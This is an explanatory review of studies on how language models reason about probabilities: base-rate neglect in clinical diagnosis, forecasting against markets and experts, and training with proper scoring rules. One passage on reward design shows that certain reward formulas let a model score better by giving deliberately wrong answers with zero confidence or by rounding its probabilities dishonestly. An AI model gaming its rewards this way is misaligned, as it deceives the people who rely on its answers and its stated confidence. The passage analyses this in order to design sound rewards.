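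The score estimates risk and does not record who had a clot, so a model that disagrees with it is not always wrong. But two descriptions of the same patient should get the same rating. The one-word format may have hurt the model's performance, since the model often had no written calculation to rely on. Even when it wrote out a Geneva score calculation, its total was right only 53% of the time with the longer wording, compared with 92% with the shorter one.

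### When an old estimate becomes the new base rate

An assistant that follows a patient over several days may be shown its own earlier estimates in the record. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Their main model, the small open Qwen3-8B, repeatedly estimated the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Showing the model its previous estimate made the next one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

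The researchers then replaced the previous estimate with a number they chose and kept the current evidence fixed. Raising this number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. An earlier estimate can be useful evidence if it reflects facts missing from the current prompt, but these numbers were arbitrary. An inflated estimate for pneumonia could persist in a record in the same way.

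The model also responded more to bad news than to good news. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Equal changes in a measurement need not be equally strong evidence, so this difference alone does not prove an error. The model's forecasts were poor even without an earlier estimate in the prompt. Their average squared error was 0.281, and answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. Seven other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also became less accurate when the prompt included their earlier estimates, but the study tested none of the leading commercial models.

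### Order and hindsight effects in GPT-4

The claim that GPT-4 shows almost no base-rate neglect in medicine comes from *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), which tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten cognitive biases. Each bias had one short case in two versions with the same clinical facts, as Petrova (2025) explains in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. The models answered both versions as each of 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, sex and location.

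In the base-rate case, about a positive viral screening test, GPT-4 corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. It showed substantial biases in the other nine cases. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis every time the case opened with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient later died and in none when the patient recovered.

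Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of the facts, so the first of these effects is a clear error. An outcome can be weak evidence about a treatment's quality, but it can hardly justify a swing from 0% to 85%. Each bias was tested with only one case, so the responses for the 500 imaginary clinicians show how consistently GPT-4 responded to that case but are little evidence of how it would respond to others. Gemini's biases followed a different pattern and were sometimes the opposite of people's.

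In a follow-up study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave an OpenAI model a general warning to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned such biases more than 100 times as often, but the overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

### A vivid detail against prevalence

A 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The most likely explanation is a common respiratory infection. If he also returned from Nigeria a week ago, malaria comes to mind. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar built 100 such cases, each with and without a detail that pointed to a less likely disease, which they call the lure. In June 2026, they asked 22 models to choose the most probable of four diagnoses, and 47 doctors and medical students answered 21 of the same cases.

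The table shows how often each group chose the lure. The "three strongest" models are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Group and instruction | Cases | Chose lure, no detail | Chose lure, with detail | Chose intended answer, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 21 | 2.0% | 27.8% | 54.6% |
| All models | 21 | 1.4% | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest | 21 | 0.1% | 59.4% | 39.0% |
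| Three strongest | 100 | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Three strongest, told to prioritize base rates | 100 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Three strongest, told to avoid missing serious diseases | 100 | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

On the 21 shared cases, every model chose the lure more often than the human participants did. But the effect was larger in those cases than in the full set. For the three strongest models, the detail increased how often they chose the lure by 59 percentage points in the shared cases and by 28 points across all 100.

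The study depends on the lure remaining less likely after the detail is added. A trip to a country where malaria is common greatly raises the probability of malaria, and the correct answer depends on how much. Physicians on the research team settled this by consensus, using prevalence data and guidelines. The researchers cite the participants' 86% agreement with the intended answers as outside support, but that figure is for the versions without the detail. Agreement was only 55% when the detail was included, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible.

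The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret because the cases stayed the same. The strongest models chose the lure half as often when told to prioritize base rates. Given this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer 75% of the time with or without the detail. The researchers turned reasoning off for all models, so the results may not apply to an assistant that reasons before it answers.

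### Prevalence against decisive evidence

An adviser can also give prevalence too much weight. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a test of 696 cases covering 58 diseases, with findings meant to determine the diagnosis by logic. The five models tested ranked the right disease first in 31.6% to 100% of cases. In 278 of its 476 errors, the weakest model named the same common disease, although the patients had 45 different ones.

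Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a subtler error in rare-disease cases. It listed the right disease among its top three 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model identified the right disease but ranked it lower because it was rare. The rankings fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as the model misreading one finding.

Adding information about absent findings raised Claude's accuracy from 84.5% to 97.0%, while adding information about present findings lowered it. Bayes' rule may explain why. Suppose a common disease is 1,000 times as frequent as a rare one. A symptom that is 50 times as likely in the rare disease still leaves the common one 20 times as probable. But if the common disease always causes a fever and the patient has none, its probability falls to zero.

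Overreacting to a vivid detail mostly affects people with common illnesses, who may face needless worry and tests. Letting prevalence override decisive evidence affects fewer people but can delay the diagnosis of a serious rare disease. Neither test can detect both errors. A model that always named the common disease would do very well on Nadkarni and Omar's cases, and ignoring prevalence would not lower a model's score on DiagRare if the findings in its cases are as decisive as intended.

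Claude Sonnet 4.6 had trouble with both tests. It chose the lure in 93% of the shared cases with the detail, but seemingly gave prevalence too much weight in DiagRare. Telling such a model to pay more attention to base rates might therefore fix the first error but worsen the second.

### Why next-word probability is not a disease probability

A hospital that runs its own model could try to estimate a patient's risk directly from the model's next-word probabilities. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using two older open models and the records of 660 hospital patients. They asked each model whether a patient had a given disease, offered the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and converted the model's scores for the two answers into a probability.

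The method always estimated a risk between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure. When it compared a patient who had a disease with one who didn't, it gave the ill patient the higher risk only about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the models to state a probability worked no better.

A model's next-word probabilities can change with the wording of the question or a preference for the option labelled A, neither of which changes what disease the patient has. If the model writes the diagnosis freely, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of one disease. As in Yang and Zhang's experiments, a model may also give nearly all its probability to the most likely answer, such as "pneumonia".

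The models' internal representations of the records did contain useful information about the patients. A conventional statistical classifier trained on these representations predicted sepsis almost as well as one trained on the original data. But the classifier had to learn from patients with known diagnoses how to turn the representations into a risk estimate.

### Missing diseases from the list

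An adviser can give a disease a sensible probability only if the adviser considers it. Doctors call the list of possible diseases the differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study by Arya Rao and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, that tested 21 models on 29 published cases. The models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, and received each case in stages, beginning with basics such as age and symptoms. All of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

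The study scored the models' lists of diseases and their decisions rather than their probabilities, so it does not measure base-rate neglect directly. A list can also be poor because it leaves out a common disease, a rare one or a dangerous one. But leaving a disease off the list has much the same effect as giving it a base rate of zero, unless the model reconsiders the list later.

Brodeur and colleagues found better early performance in a study of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. They scored whether each list contained the right diagnosis, so a list could pass while omitting other diseases that a doctor should have considered.

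### Giving the calculation to a separate program

Some systems calculate the probabilities outside the language model. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, MoBayes, designed for medical conversations. Its language model only turns the patient's words into structured facts and puts a separate program's questions into plain language. The program holds a table with the base rate of each disease and the probability of each symptom given that disease. After every answer, it applies Bayes' rule and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. If the patient hedges, for example by saying "I think I had a fever", the program gives the answer less weight.

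The program names a disease once that disease's posterior probability passes a set threshold. If it runs out of questions first, it gives no diagnosis. A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer but more reliable diagnoses. It can also replace the base rates with local ones without retraining the language model, and inspect how each answer changed the probabilities.

In tests with simulated patients, MoBayes with a small, cheap model outperformed larger models that ran the whole conversation. In one benchmark, MoBayes had an advantage because its probability table came from about a million records in the same artificial dataset as the test patients. Kesmen and colleagues therefore also built tables by asking a leading language model for the probabilities, and MoBayes still did better than that model working alone. This suggests that the separation itself helps. However, Filbry and colleagues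 found little benefit from similar scaffolding in the game of twenty questions when 2026 models used reasoning, so the advantage may depend on the task and the reasoning setting.

The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that symptoms are independent once the disease is known. Suppose a disease has a 10% base rate, and fever and chills are each three times as likely in people who have it. If the two symptoms always occur together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of disease given both symptoms is 25%. Treating them as independent gives 50%. The program also cannot diagnose a disease missing from its table.

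Exact arithmetic cannot correct a wrong base rate either. If the table contained GPT-4's 72% for the smoker's pneumonia, the program's answer would also be too high, but a doctor could find the figure and replace it.

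## Forecasts of real events

A model forecasting whether a particular company will go public by March has to find the base rate as well as weigh the evidence, because nobody keeps a count for such an event the way a hospital can count how many of its patients with a cough have pneumonia. In 2026, the best AI systems built for forecasting were about as accurate as expert human forecasters. Models that answered from memory, without access to the news, did only slightly better than giving every event the same probability.

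### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a group of similar past events. The base rate is the share of those events in which the outcome occurred, and forecasters adjust it for what is different about the present case. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that uses only questions with answers not yet known, includes a prompt with instructions for models to begin this way. The prompt's example is a president seeking re-election, with a base rate of 60%.

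Two reasonable reference classes can give very different starting probabilities. Suppose that 30 presidents in a region have sought re-election and 18 of them, or 60%, won. Ten of the 30 ran during a recession, and three of those, or 30%, won. The current president will also run during a recession, and a new poll result is twice as likely if the president is going to win as if the president is going to lose. A forecaster who starts from 60% raises the odds from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. One who starts from 30% raises them from 0.43 to 0.86, or 46%. Both forecasters apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about who is the favourite.

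The narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer elections. Its 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for the broader class. One compromise adds ten imaginary elections at the broad class's rate to the ten real ones, which gives (3 + 6)/20, or 45%. The poll raises this to 62%. The number of imaginary elections is a judgement. A forecaster who starts from the narrow class should not count the recession again as evidence against the president.

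### Calibration and discrimination

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. They check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In this invented example, three people forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen.

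| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 40% for all 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated and informative | 10% for 50, 70% for 50 | 5 and 35 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 0% for 50, 100% for 50 | 5 and 35 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it:

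Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of forecasts and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the events happen, but the forecasts don't help anyone who needs to know which events will happen. The third separates likely from unlikely events as well as the second does, but 10% of the events that forecaster calls impossible happen. The third forecaster still beats the base rate, so a model can beat the base rate and still be badly overconfident.

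### Forecasts without search

In September 2026, Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The models were given only the question and could not search. On about 1,500 questions with outcomes from the end of June 2025 or later, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the events, would have scored 0.216. The larger of two older Qwen2.5 models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller did worse.

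The researchers split the score for Claude Opus into a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of its error came from failing to tell which events would happen, and some of that error was unavoidable. The study did not compare the models with market prices, which would have shown roughly how predictable the events were.

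Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that leading models are systematically overconfident. The finding comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which tested five models, again without search, on 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi with outcomes from October and November 2025. Nel reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24. GPT-5.2, with its longest reasoning setting, scored 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 40 percentage points.

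The GPT-5.2 figure probably results from an error in how the study interpreted the answers. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer. The study would then have counted a "no" given with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". On this reading, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80% and it was right 65% of the time, so it was still overconfident, but by 15 points instead of 40. The three other models with poor scores show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. The study is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that long reasoning harms calibration.

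Claude's forecasts roughly fit the requested format but were somewhat overconfident. Fourteen of the 20 events it rated at least 90% likely happened, as did 7 of the 36 it rated less than 10% likely.

### Forecasts against market prices

A market price is harder to beat than a base rate because it reflects what many traders know. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million questions, crowd and market forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some areas.

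Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi questions from October 2025 to January 2026. Each model forecast every question at five points in the market's life, with and without web search, and never saw the price. The researchers compared Brier scores using

skill = 1 − (model's score / market's score),

which is positive when the model beats the market. With search, four models beat it just after it opened, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. All ten lost to it just before it closed, when Claude scored −0.829. Over all five points, Claude came closest to the market, at −0.068.

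The skill formula exaggerates the late decline. If a model's Brier score is 0.04 worse than the market's, its skill is −0.2 when the market scores 0.20, but −0.8 when traders are nearly certain and the market scores 0.05. Still, Claude did much better when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, the forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of cases with a price between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of those with a price below 10% or above 90%. The study gives no margins of error, and many of these cases are repeated forecasts of the same event.

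In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models web search and $10,000 each in real money to trade in 29 series of Kalshi markets from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models traded for only the last four weeks, the average loss was 1.1%.

The models could have lost money even if their probabilities were calibrated. The forecaster who always says 40% is calibrated, but would buy every contract priced below 40 cents. If the prices were right, those purchases would break even on average before trading costs and lose money after them. Profit also depends on when and how much a trader bets, and the slot-machine experiments showed that these decisions can go wrong even when the odds are known.

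### Forecasts against experts

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. On questions generated from data series, such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary standings, which require at least 225 resolved questions per entry.

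The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. But the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

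With hundreds of entries, some will do well by luck. *The copier line*, a reanalysis from August 2026, compares 527 entries with a forecaster who repeats the market price shown with each question. It finds that 442 did significantly worse than this copier, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, one of Cassi's entries and the superforecasters' median forecast did significantly better.

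Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus do not need the adjustment, because people and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Bots could search the news but not see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the following tournament, their lead was only 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

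This near-tie involves only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Someone who asks a chatbot about next year's house prices may therefore get a worse forecast than the tournament results suggest.

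### Telling the errors apart

A poor forecast can come from base-rate neglect, overconfidence or missing information. A forecaster who neglects base rates will, on average, overestimate the probability of rare kinds of event and underestimate the probability of common ones. An overconfident forecaster may have the right average for each kind of event but give probabilities too close to 0% or 100% on individual questions. A forecaster who lacks information can be perfectly calibrated, and reading the news should help them distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

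An ordinary calibration table cannot distinguish base-rate neglect from overconfidence. If events that a model rates at 60% happen only 30% of the time, the model may have ignored how rare such events are, or it may have given too much weight to a rumour. Sorting the questions by how often events of their kind occur would help, but the studies above sort them at most by topic, so they do not clearly measure base-rate neglect.

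The evidence for missing information is better, because *TimeSeek* ran the same models with and without search. Search improved all ten models' overall skill. The change in skill ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 just after a market opened and from +0.73 to +1.71 just before it closed, when there was more news to find. The gains near closing are larger partly because the skill formula magnifies late differences.

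In 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time, however, search made the forecasts worse. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search but fell to −0.484 with it. Missing information can't explain that drop. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) attributes similar failures to models relying on rumours, giving recent events too much weight and losing track of the exact question. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that small models changed their forecasts in response to minor news even when human forecasters did not. These models seem to update too much, although ignoring the base rate could produce the same forecasts.

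### Asking for the base rate first

If models neglect base rates, asking them to give a base rate first should improve their forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 prompts on 100 questions from December 2024. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and could not search. The table shows how each instruction changed the average Brier score compared with simply asking for a probability.

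| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events happened | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the last change was statistically significant, and it made the forecasts worse. With that instruction, the average forecast was 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request.

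Results from newer models give little reason to expect more from such prompts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested a reference-class prompt on recent models, including Claude Fable 5, that had to forecast the results of economic studies. The prompt did not consistently improve accuracy. Current models may already look for a base rate without being told to, or the one they find may be wrong. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), for example, the model generates a question about how often similar events have happened, answers it from memory, and bases its forecast on that answer. A better test would supply a correctly counted base rate for some questions and withhold it for others.

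Even a correctly counted base rate can mislead when the world is changing quickly. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but they would not have a long run of misses in the same direction.

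### Leaked outcomes

Most of the tests without live trading used events that were already over, so a model might have known the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In parametric leakage, the outcome was in the model's training data. In feature leakage, the information supplied for the forecast includes something from after the forecast date, such as a misdated news article.

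Leakage is a serious objection to some early claims of human-level forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The system may have had access to some of the answers, because of confusion about when the model's training data ended or wrong dates in Google's search results. The researchers also adjusted the system's probabilities to improve calibration, but not the crowd's.

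The Polymarket study shows less sign of leakage. Its Claude models scored 0.196 to 0.220 on questions from before 2025, whose outcomes could have been in their training data, and slightly better on later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data extended to January 2026, so it could also have included the outcomes of about 480 of the 1,152 later questions the model answered. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions.

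In *TimeSeek*, search helped most just before a market closed. Some of that gain could be leakage, because the date filter on the searches may have let through later articles, which would also have helped most then. Leakage can't have been widespread, because every model still did worse than the market at that point.

Live tests rule out memorisation more directly, because training data cannot contain outcomes that have not happened yet. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments are both live tests, so memorised outcomes cannot explain why the best systems came close to the experts in 2026.

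## Training models to give calibrated probabilities

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers rewarded language models for stating honest probabilities, and the models became much better calibrated. The gains were largest on questions like those used in training. None of these experiments directly measured the gambler's fallacy or base-rate neglect, so it is unclear how much such training would help someone who asks about a losing streak or a screening test.

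### How training can create the errors

When a language model learns from text, its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each next word. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that this is already a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. But the model is forecasting words, so if 70% of writers who describe five heads in a row go on to say that tails is due, the best forecast gives "due" a 70% chance, regardless of the coin's actual chance of landing tails.

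*Embers of autoregression* (2024) argues that this training also biases answers towards common text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given a prompt depends on how well the two fit and on how common the output is. When a task has only one right answer, such as decoding a simple letter cipher, how common the output is should not matter, because nothing else fits. But a model's estimates of fit are imperfect, so it can produce a common phrase instead of the right one. This might explain why the models that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. But the idea that training on human text causes a particular fallacy is still conjecture, and the models that alternated more than people do in made-up coin tosses can't simply have been copying people.

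Evidence on how training on human ratings affects calibration is mixed. If raters prefer confident answers, or answers that agree with them, training on their ratings should encourage such answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. It also cites a 2023 finding that models trained on ratings were better calibrated in their stated probabilities than in their next-word probabilities.

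There is better evidence that rewarding only correctness can harm calibration. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model sometimes had to guess. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

The researchers then asked for the model's confidence in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This calibration gap was 37 percentage points, the same as if the model had claimed 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, but the gap grew from 40 points before training to 46 after.

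### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let p be the true probability of an event and r the reported one. The event happens with probability p, which gives a Brier score of (1 − r)², and otherwise the score is r². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term of the result does not depend on the report r. The second term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

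For the person with the positive screening test, p is 7.5%. If a model reports 80%, its expected score is 0.069 + 0.526 = 0.595, compared with 0.069 for the honest report. An honest report also gets the best expected logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened. The table compares both scores with a reward for right answers alone, where the grader counts any risk below 50% as "healthy".

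| Reported risk | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Chance of being marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.075 | infinite | 92.5% |
| 7.5% | 0.069 | 0.27 | 92.5% |
| 40% | 0.175 | 0.54 | 92.5% |
| 80% | 0.595 | 1.51 | 7.5% |

A reward for right answers alone does not favor reporting 7.5% over 0% or 40%. The Brier score favors 7.5%, but rounding it down to 0% worsens the score only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a single ill patient who had been given 0% would make the total penalty infinite.

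Some penalties based on distance from the outcome reward dishonest reports. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.139 for reporting the honest 7.5% and only 0.075 for reporting 0%. A model trained this way would learn to round its probabilities to 0% or 100%.

Proper scoring rules are also directly linked to decisions. Sun and colleagues use the result that the Brier score is twice the loss from acting on the stated probability, averaged over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. At a threshold of 20%, for example, the loss is 0.2 for a needless treatment and 0.8 for a missed disease, as in the screening decision described earlier. Other proper scoring rules weight some thresholds more than others.

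### Learning from single outcomes

The derivation applies to average scores, but training usually scores one outcome at a time. If the patient turns out to be ill, the report of 80% scores 0.04 and the correct 7.5% scores 0.86, so training on this case moves the model's estimate in the wrong direction.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested how much this noise matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the true answers and a second on random outcomes, using each true answer as a probability. If the answer was 40, the second copy had a 40% chance of being graded against 100 and was otherwise graded against 0. A third copy was rewarded only for using the right format. The copy trained on random outcomes ended up closer to the copy trained on true answers in one run, and closer to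 the format-only copy in another.

Levy therefore used the market prices of 512 Polymarket questions as training targets. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. This shows the small model learned to imitate the market, but not that it was better at forecasting events. A model trained this way would also learn the market's mistakes.

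### Five scoring rules, one training method

Real outcomes can also work as a training signal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the outcomes of 7,076 questions about news events. For each question, the model read articles from before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. Training then made the model more likely to produce the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers did this with each of five proper scoring rules, keeping everything else the same.

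Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two rules were Beta(2,8), which gives the most weight to thresholds at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives the most weight to thresholds near 50%.

All five have the same best answer, but they differ in how strongly they correct particular mistakes. If an event happens, the Brier score's added penalty for having said 2% instead of 10% is 1.7 times its added penalty for having said 50% instead of 60%. Under the logarithmic score, it is almost nine times as large.

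The table shows results on 965 new questions, 28.5% of which had the answer "yes". Ranking is the chance that a model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration gap, in points | Ranking | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 | 72% | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 | 74% | 454 |
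| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 75% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 74% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 | 74% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 | 74% | 2,692 |

Every rule improved the Brier score. For comparison, always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Most of the improvement came from better calibration, since the models became only slightly better at predicting which events would happen. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it gives little weight to mistakes about unlikely events, and most events in the set did not happen.

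The differences between the other rules are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When the researchers ran the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the logarithmic models had a slightly better average Brier score, and the two groups ranked events equally well. The logarithmic models still had a smaller average calibration gap, 4.3 points compared with 6.6. Using a statistical model of the errors, the researchers also estimated that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more relevant information, while the logarithmic ones varied less at random.

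### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

When a model chooses its own answer and states its confidence in it, a scoring rule alone can backfire. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correctness. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence,

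reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true chance.

The logarithmic score does not work in this sum. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Turtel and colleagues could use the logarithmic score safely because their model forecast fixed events and could not choose its answer.

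On the questions with missing paragraphs, the combined reward reduced the calibration gap from 37 points to 3. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when the reward was for correctness alone. On the six other sets of questions, the combined reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21. This is a large improvement, but an adviser whose confidence is typically wrong by 21 points is still poorly calibrated.

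A similar experiment on mathematics reduced the gap from 26 points to 10. First training the model on 500 worked examples, with analyses of uncertainty written by another model, reduced the gap to 8 points. But this extra step lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

These experiments concern a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. Someone who tests positive for a disease needs to know how likely they are to have it, and a model can be highly confident in its calculation that this chance is 7.5%. Making the model's confidence in its answers better calibrated doesn't guarantee that its estimates of such risks will be better calibrated too.

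### Rewards for beliefs and decisions

Sun and colleagues trained models on the probability, on the decision that follows from it, or on both. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, and three kinds of problem: tables of past cases, descriptions of the weather before possible hail, and notes about simulated patients. They knew the true probability for every problem, so the reward did not depend on a single random outcome.

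They compared four reward designs:

- **Beliefs only:** the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities.
- **Decisions only:** the reward is 1 minus the regret, as a share of the largest possible regret.
- **Both, separately:** half the training examples use the reward for beliefs and half the reward for decisions.
- **Both, in sequence:** the model states a probability and earns the reward for beliefs, then sees the costs and earns a second reward if its choice fits the probability it stated.

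The researchers then tested decisions both in a separate conversation and in the same conversation after the model had stated a probability. The table shows how much each design changed the belief loss (the part of regret caused by a wrong probability) and the total regret. Changes are relative to the untrained model tested in the same way and are given as percentages of the maximum regret, so negative numbers are improvements.

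| Problem and reward | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversation | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, beliefs only | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
| Weather, decisions only | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
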